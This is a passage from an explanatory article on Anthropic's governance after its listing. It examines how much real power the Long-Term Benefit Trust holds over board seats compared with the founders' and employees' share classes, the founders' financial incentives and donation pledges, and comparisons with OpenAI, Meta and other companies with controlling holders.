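| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Three of the seven directors | The trust |
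| A fourth director | The trust nominates; a board committee that the founders expect to control must agree |
| The other three directors | Shareholders, so in practice the founders |
| Shareholder proposals | Shareholders, so in practice the founders |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | The board |

The trust can fill only three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board by itself. Formally it also elects a fourth director, giving it the majority that Anthropic describes, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the nominating committee's consent. It would therefore be more accurate to say that neither the trust nor the founders can choose a majority without the other.

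Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The Nasdaq exchange normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, so an executive is allowed to help choose one of the trust's own directors.

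If Anthropic's trustees thought the company was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't forbid the release or dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could try to persuade the directors or replace the three directors they choose alone, but the new directors would still need a fourth vote. This might work in a dispute that lasts months, such as whether to build a certain kind of system at all, but it would be slow if the release were only days away.

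An empty board seat can weaken the trust further. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force.

The trustees' backgrounds also matter. The first five included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who left in 2024 for a US government post. The four in office at the time of the filing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them good at governance but not specialists in AI safety. They would probably need outside help to dispute a claim by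 Anthropic's engineers that a model was safe. The board has a safety and risk committee too, but its two members in October were the head of a drug company and a former White House official.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement. It called this a failsafe for an experimental design and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but it didn't publish how large they were. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

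That objection was reasonable at the time, since Amazon, Google and the venture funds owned so much of the company. According to loops, the version of the charter in force before the listing required both the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. It contained no way for shareholders to overrule the trust, so loops inferred that the rule allowing them to do so must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October.

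Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them. The employees vote through another new class of shares, Class E, which pays nothing and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to use these shares as tie-breakers on some issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees are now better placed than outside investors to remove the trust's protection.

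This is an improvement if the main danger is a hedge fund that wants faster releases. It is less reassuring in light of OpenAI's crisis, when staff with valuable shares helped to defeat the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could vote instead. A release that adds 20% to the share price would make many of them much richer, and, having built the model, they might also sincerely believe that it is safe.

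On the other hand, the founders would need the employees' support, and many employees joined Anthropic because of its safety work. If the founders wanted to remove trustees who had blocked a dangerous model, the employees might refuse, and the trust would survive. Employees also know more about the models than any outside shareholder. Class E could therefore protect the trust from the founders or help the founders defeat it, depending on what the employees think at the time.

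Some people think it is a strength that investors can get around the trust. In June the scholarly paper that Fortune discusses rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because a large majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Trustees might block a useful medical model out of excessive fear, or choose successors who care more about their own influence than about safety. Without a check from investors, five trustees who elect their own successors would be accountable to almost no one. But investors could also use this power against good trustees, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the trustees who lost had been good or bad.

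Owners can also get around an independent body without overruling it. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, with that board's support, that it would stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever, which still controlled the business, then sold the Israeli operation to a local company that kept selling the ice cream there.

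The trust may become stronger over time. According to Anthropic's final prospectus, if the group that controls the Class F share has fewer than three founders left for 90 days, the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. Those directors would serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports, so a hostile investor couldn't replace them all at one meeting.

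### What the founders' own shares change

Defenders of Anthropic's design say its purpose is protection from shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company told buyers its decisions may conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Shareholders would find it hard to claim later that they had not been warned. The amoral bidder in Hart and Zingales's example would also fail to gain control, because she could buy every Class A share and still be outvoted.

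But the founders are among the largest individual shareholders. Each founder's stake was worth about $20bn at the offer price and $30bn by early December. If a slower release then cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose $3bn. The structure keeps outside investors out of most decisions, but the seven founders it leaves in charge have a very strong financial interest in the share price themselves.

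The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Fortune estimated in October that the pledged shares could be worth nearly $80bn. At the offer price they are worth about $110bn, and a founder who keeps the pledge still has shares worth $4bn.

The pledge doesn't change which plan makes a founder richer, because giving away shares reduces her gain from a shortcut and her loss from a disaster by the same proportion. It does reduce how much she loses by choosing the less profitable plan. Each founder owns about 1.3% of Anthropic. In the $1tn example, a founder with that stake would lose $65m if the company adopted the second safety measure, or $13m if she had already given away 80% of her shares. A founder with even a mild concern for other people could easily accept losing $13m, though losing $65m shouldn't trouble a billionaire much either.

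This assumes that she doesn't care about the money she gives away. If she wants it to cure malaria or pay for safety research, a fall in the share price leaves less money for her cause, so she has much the same interest in the price as before the pledge. Jaan Tallinn's reasons for holding AI shares show how a generous person can come to want their price to rise. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so another good cause gains when Anthropic does well.

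Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of her shares without losing her say over the Class F vote. Founders who did that would be more like the trustees, with great power over the company and little money in it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that their interests might then differ from other shareholders'. They might use that freedom to be more careful, but they might also care more about beating OpenAI than about money or safety, and nobody could vote them out.

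The company still needs other people's money. Even after the listing, its cash covers only about a quarter of its computing commitments, so around $660bn has to come from sales or new investors. It isn't short of cash yet, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9bn. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors to be patient. Even investors without votes can refuse to buy its next bond, and engineers can move to a rival if their shares lose half their value.

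For this reason, the structure probably protects caution best when caution costs the company little. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in the Head Topics article that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when the trust was already in place. The company delayed training in November, which shows that its founders will accept some delay, but it had plenty of money and a rising share price at the time. No conflict between the founders and the trust has become public.

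### Founders and shareholders elsewhere

Some older companies have structures similar to Anthropic's. At the New York Times, a family trust holds most of a special class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors, and this has protected the newspaper from takeovers for decades. But the family also owns part of the business, so its trustees, unlike Anthropic's, are not financially disinterested.

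| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Do they profit when the shares rise? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, through a large stake |
| Anthropic | The trust, with the founders' consent for one seat | The trustees don't; the founders do |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
| Microsoft | Its shareholders in general | Yes |

Meta shows that protection from shareholders doesn't in itself make a company cautious. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes with a much smaller share of the stock. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to settle concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution than Zuckerberg did, but they couldn't outvote him. At Microsoft, where each share has one vote and no founder is in control, investors could in principle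 replace the board either for a reckless release or for being too careful.

Anthropic divides control among seven people, so one reckless person should be less dangerous there than at Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. But the seven have worked together for years, several for more than a decade, so they may agree too easily. If they miss something, they don't have to fear an outside shareholder who notices it.

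Investors who dislike share structures that keep founders in control rarely refuse to buy. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class fell slightly behind. Founder control may have helped the companies with several classes, or only the most promising companies may have been able to insist on it. Either way, founders can probably keep control and still raise money, whether they want control for the sake of safety or for other reasons.
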